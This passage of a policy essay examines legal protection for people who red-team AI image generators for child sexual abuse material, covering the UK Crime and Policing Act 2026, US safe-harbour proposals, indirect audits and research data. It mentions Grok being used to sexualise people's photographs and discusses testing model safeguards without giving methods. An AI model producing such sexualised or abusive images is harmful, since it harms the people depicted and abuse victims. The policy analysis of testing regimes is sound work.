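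The existing policy probably doesn't cover AI-generated sexual images. Geiger and Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy note that legal protections for security research generally don't cover tests for other harms, such as synthetic intimate images. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research from a separate anti-circumvention law, reasoning that common ways of getting around a model's safeguards don't break that law. The decision reassured researchers about copyright law but didn't protect them from criminal law on CSAM.

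The Justice Department could also make private agreements with individual companies. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that this would not scale and would favour companies with good contacts in Washington. She prefers a narrow act of Congress, which would last longest and could also protect testers from state charges.

### The British testing defence

English law already let people possess indecent images of children if they had a legitimate reason, but that defence did not extend to making them. The IWF (2025) said this made AI products difficult to test, because a tester might create criminal images by accident.

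Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to people they have authorised to test technology. The section exempts no one until ministers make those regulations. The purpose of the test must be to find out whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to do so.

Section 112 lists twelve offences that the defence can cover in England and Wales, with similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. They include making or possessing indecent images of children, having an image generator designed to make them, possessing extreme pornography, and creating intimate images of adults without consent. Another is possessing a "paedophile manual", so testers could also check whether a chatbot gives advice on abusing children. The list leaves out two pornography offences that the same Act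 creates, but ministers can add to it.

The government's first version of the exemption covered only child abuse image-generators. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025), in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told the opposition that the wider version would better protect adults, particularly women. Parliament widened both the ban and the research exemption in the same Act, so taboo does not always stop legislators from making an exception, at least when they can present it as child protection.

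The Act requires several steps before anyone can use the defence:

1. Ministers draft regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. Ministers authorise particular testers, and may set conditions and charge fees to recover their costs.
4. A tester charged with a listed offence can then rely on the defence.

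Parliament has no vote on individual authorisations. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) compares them to contracts or ordinary regulatory decisions, and says ministers need to be able to change them quickly as AI develops. The regulations can make it a crime, punishable only by a fine, for an authorised tester to ignore the safety conditions.

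The Act does not limit who may apply. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF. Ministers could also authorise officials. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, expects a "small number" of authorised organisations. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* lists academics among the experts who will help design the conditions, but not among its examples of testers.

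Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only let ministers make regulations for a testing defence. Until ministers do so, the legal position of British testers stays the same. The Act sets no deadline for these regulations, though it could easily have done so. It does set one for a separate power to extend online safety duties to AI services. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress with that power by 31 December 2026, unless they have already put forward draft regulations.

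The defence applies only to offences under British law, but many leading AI developers are American. If a licensed British charity tested a model with the developer's engineers in California, those engineers could still face charges in the United States.

AISI and Thorn have published a voluntary safety protocol for AI developers and hosting sites. It recommends ways to design models that are harder to misuse, and suggests how hosting sites can monitor other people's models and restrict access to them. It also lists unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data. The protocol creates no legal defence, but unlike the Act, it includes guidance on how companies should act on test results.

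### American proposals

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* urged states to create a safe harbour, which would protect people from liability if they meet set conditions. It would cover good-faith efforts to detect and report child exploitation, preserve evidence, and carry out safety research and red teaming, but not negligent or reckless conduct. OpenAI also wants federal protection for "good-faith image-based red teaming", which suggests that image tests worry its lawyers more than text tests do. Two state attorneys general, the head of an alliance of attorneys general and NCMEC's president contributed supportive statements, but none of them mentioned the safe harbour.

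OpenAI also recommends that state law make clear that a person who deliberately asks a model for CSAM commits an attempt even if the model refuses. This rule is sensible for offenders, but it makes the safe harbour more necessary. Without that protection, an outside tester could be guilty of a crime for checking whether a model refuses such requests, even if it does.

Pfefferkorn wrote an opinion article after users of X used Grok to sexualise people's photographs. According to Newser's summary, she called for immediate hearings and a federal safe harbour, and recalled that the Justice Department protected security researchers only after major Russian hacks. Grok is an imperfect example of the need for a safe harbour, though. Campaigners estimated that more than 99 percent of its sexualised images appeared to show adults, and xAI could have tested whether Grok would undress adults using photographs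 of consenting volunteers, with no risk of making CSAM.

No bill introduced in Congress since mid-2026 seems to offer a safe harbour for testing. The SAFE AI Act, introduced in the Senate on 21 July, would ban federal agencies from using certain AI models (AIP, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, 2026). If the banned models are the ones that can produce abuse images, someone will need a lawful way to identify them. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary advice on removing known CSAM from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*.

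The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, a House bill from 2025, would make testers' legal position worse. Some people accused of child pornography offences can now argue in their defence that no actual minor was involved in making the image, and the bill would abolish that defence. The bill was still in committee in July 2026.

Pfefferkorn suggests modelling a safe harbour on the REPORT Act of 2024, a short law that made companies keep the contents of their CSAM reports for a year. The Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. But legislators may find a safe harbour much harder to defend in public, because it would give companies immunity, while the REPORT Act mainly gave them new duties.

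### Audits that create no illegal images

Developers can learn a good deal without producing anything illegal. They can compare their training data with the digital fingerprints of known CSAM and use a model's lawful output to estimate what else it could produce. Thorn reasons that if a model can draw both children and nude adults, it can combine the two.

Inferences of this kind can usefully warn of a risk, but they are weak evidence that a model is safe. Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from an experiment in which her team automatically filtered out about 94 percent of a model's training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. A company that had filtered its data as thoroughly might wrongly conclude that its model could not depict children.

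Indirect audits also reveal little about safeguards. A commercial image service usually filters requests and outputs, and its developer needs to know how often the model and both filters fail together. Tests on lawful substitutes can estimate that rate only if the filters treat the substitutes as they would treat illegal material. AISI calls the indirect methods that most companies use "imperfect".

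These audits therefore reduce the need for an exemption but don't remove it. A law could require testers to use lawful methods first and allow direct tests only for questions those methods can't answer. That would keep the number of illegal images low and give developers a reason to improve the lawful methods.

Even perfect testing before release would leave much of the problem unsolved, because many offenders use open models, which they can download and retrain at home. AISI acknowledges that checks on the original model cannot fully prevent misuse after retraining. Testing is most useful for mainstream services, but staff at mainstream platforms told the Stanford researchers that they thought AI-generated CSAM was still uncommon there. No one has measured whether red teaming reduces the amount of CSAM in circulation, so the case for an exemption is also being made without that evidence.

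### Impostors, large companies and outside researchers

Offenders might pose as testers and use an exemption as an excuse in court, though it would not give them any new ability, since they can already download a model. To address this, Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. Requiring a licence is at least as strict, because police can check whether the defendant had one before the test. The weakest design would be a broad good-faith defence that anyone could claim after an arrest.

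Strict rules about who counts as a tester also exclude honest outsiders. Under Pfefferkorn's rule, a university researcher who suspects that a model is unsafe would need a contract with the company that makes it. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) included an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith independent research on their models. A company that promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts still can't protect them from prosecution. Outside researchers therefore need both the company's promise and an exemption in criminal law.

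Under the British system, ministers can license outside testers such as universities without asking any company, but it is uncertain whether they will. Fees that are trivial for a large developer could keep a small research group from applying. The Act doesn't require testers to publish their findings, although ministers could make publication a condition. If the findings weren't published, the public would have to trust the company's account of its own product. The Act sets no deadline for answering applications, whereas American officials now have 45 days to act on some applications to study Schedule I drugs.

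Some members of Congress dislike doing AI companies a favour. Pfefferkorn told Mithani she had heard the argument that "Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped". This objection justifies limiting the exemption, but not refusing it. Congress could protect the test while leaving the company fully liable for what its released product does. It could also make testing compulsory, as the children's charity NSPCC wants Britain to do (Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*). Companies could then no longer cite the law as a reason for not testing.

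The law needs a separate rule for liability after a test. A company that finds a flaw and releases the model anyway knows more than a company that never tested, and a court might hold that knowledge against it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) presents a hypothetical in which people who published a generative model are arrested for facilitating CSAM, and describes whether this could happen as a complex legal question. If testing increases a company's legal risk, an exemption for the test alone will not persuade many companies to run it.

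The most serious objection is that a model trained on photographs of real child abuse might, when tested, produce an image that draws on a real victim, who never agreed to it. Test images could also leak, and looking at them can harm the testers. The number of images depends on how testing works. If a model refuses all of a tester's 3,000 attempts, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the test has created no illegal images. If the model does fail and the tester stops at the first failure, the test creates one image, or one batch, and the developer knows there is something to fix. Testing a well-protected model would therefore produce few images, although measuring exactly how badly a weak model fails could produce many.

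Some people will think it wrong to make even one such image, whatever the purpose, and counting images cannot answer that objection. But the choice is between two ways of protecting children, not between children and money. The law already reflects comparable choices by allowing police officers and NCMEC staff to handle photographs of real abuse.

### Data for judging the laws themselves

Permission to test models would not help anyone find out whether the laws on AI-generated images work. A criminologist can study whether a ban reduces abuse without generating anything, but she needs records of reports, charges, sentences and later offences that show which cases involved AI.

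Those records are poor. The Stanford researchers found that mainstream platforms report CSAM without systematically trying to establish whether AI made it, leaving that to NCMEC and the police. OpenAI recommends that companies label the material they report as confirmed or very likely AI-generated, suspected AI-generated, or unknown. This would take little effort and make the yearly totals much easier to interpret. Companies could still mislabel material, so someone would need to check a sample of the labels against investigators' later findings.

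The REPORT Act's one-year rule for keeping records helps police investigate cases, but a study of reoffending has to follow people for five years or more. Researchers would need long-term access to court and police records with the names removed, and the law would have to require agencies to supply them. Michigan's registry records show how much such data can reveal, but Hanson and colleagues worked on them as experts for people suing the state, and an evaluation shouldn't depend on a lawsuit.

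Researchers who interview people who use synthetic images would need a different protection. In the United States, they can obtain a federal certificate of confidentiality, which generally stops courts from forcing them to identify participants. The certificate doesn't override state laws that require people to report child abuse, so a researcher would have to tell participants what she could not keep secret.

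The British defence applies only to testing whether technology can create prohibited material, so it would not cover any of this work. To count AI cases accurately, researchers would need software that tells synthetic images from real photographs. The defence probably wouldn't cover even a test of that software, unless the test formed part of an authorised check on an image generator.
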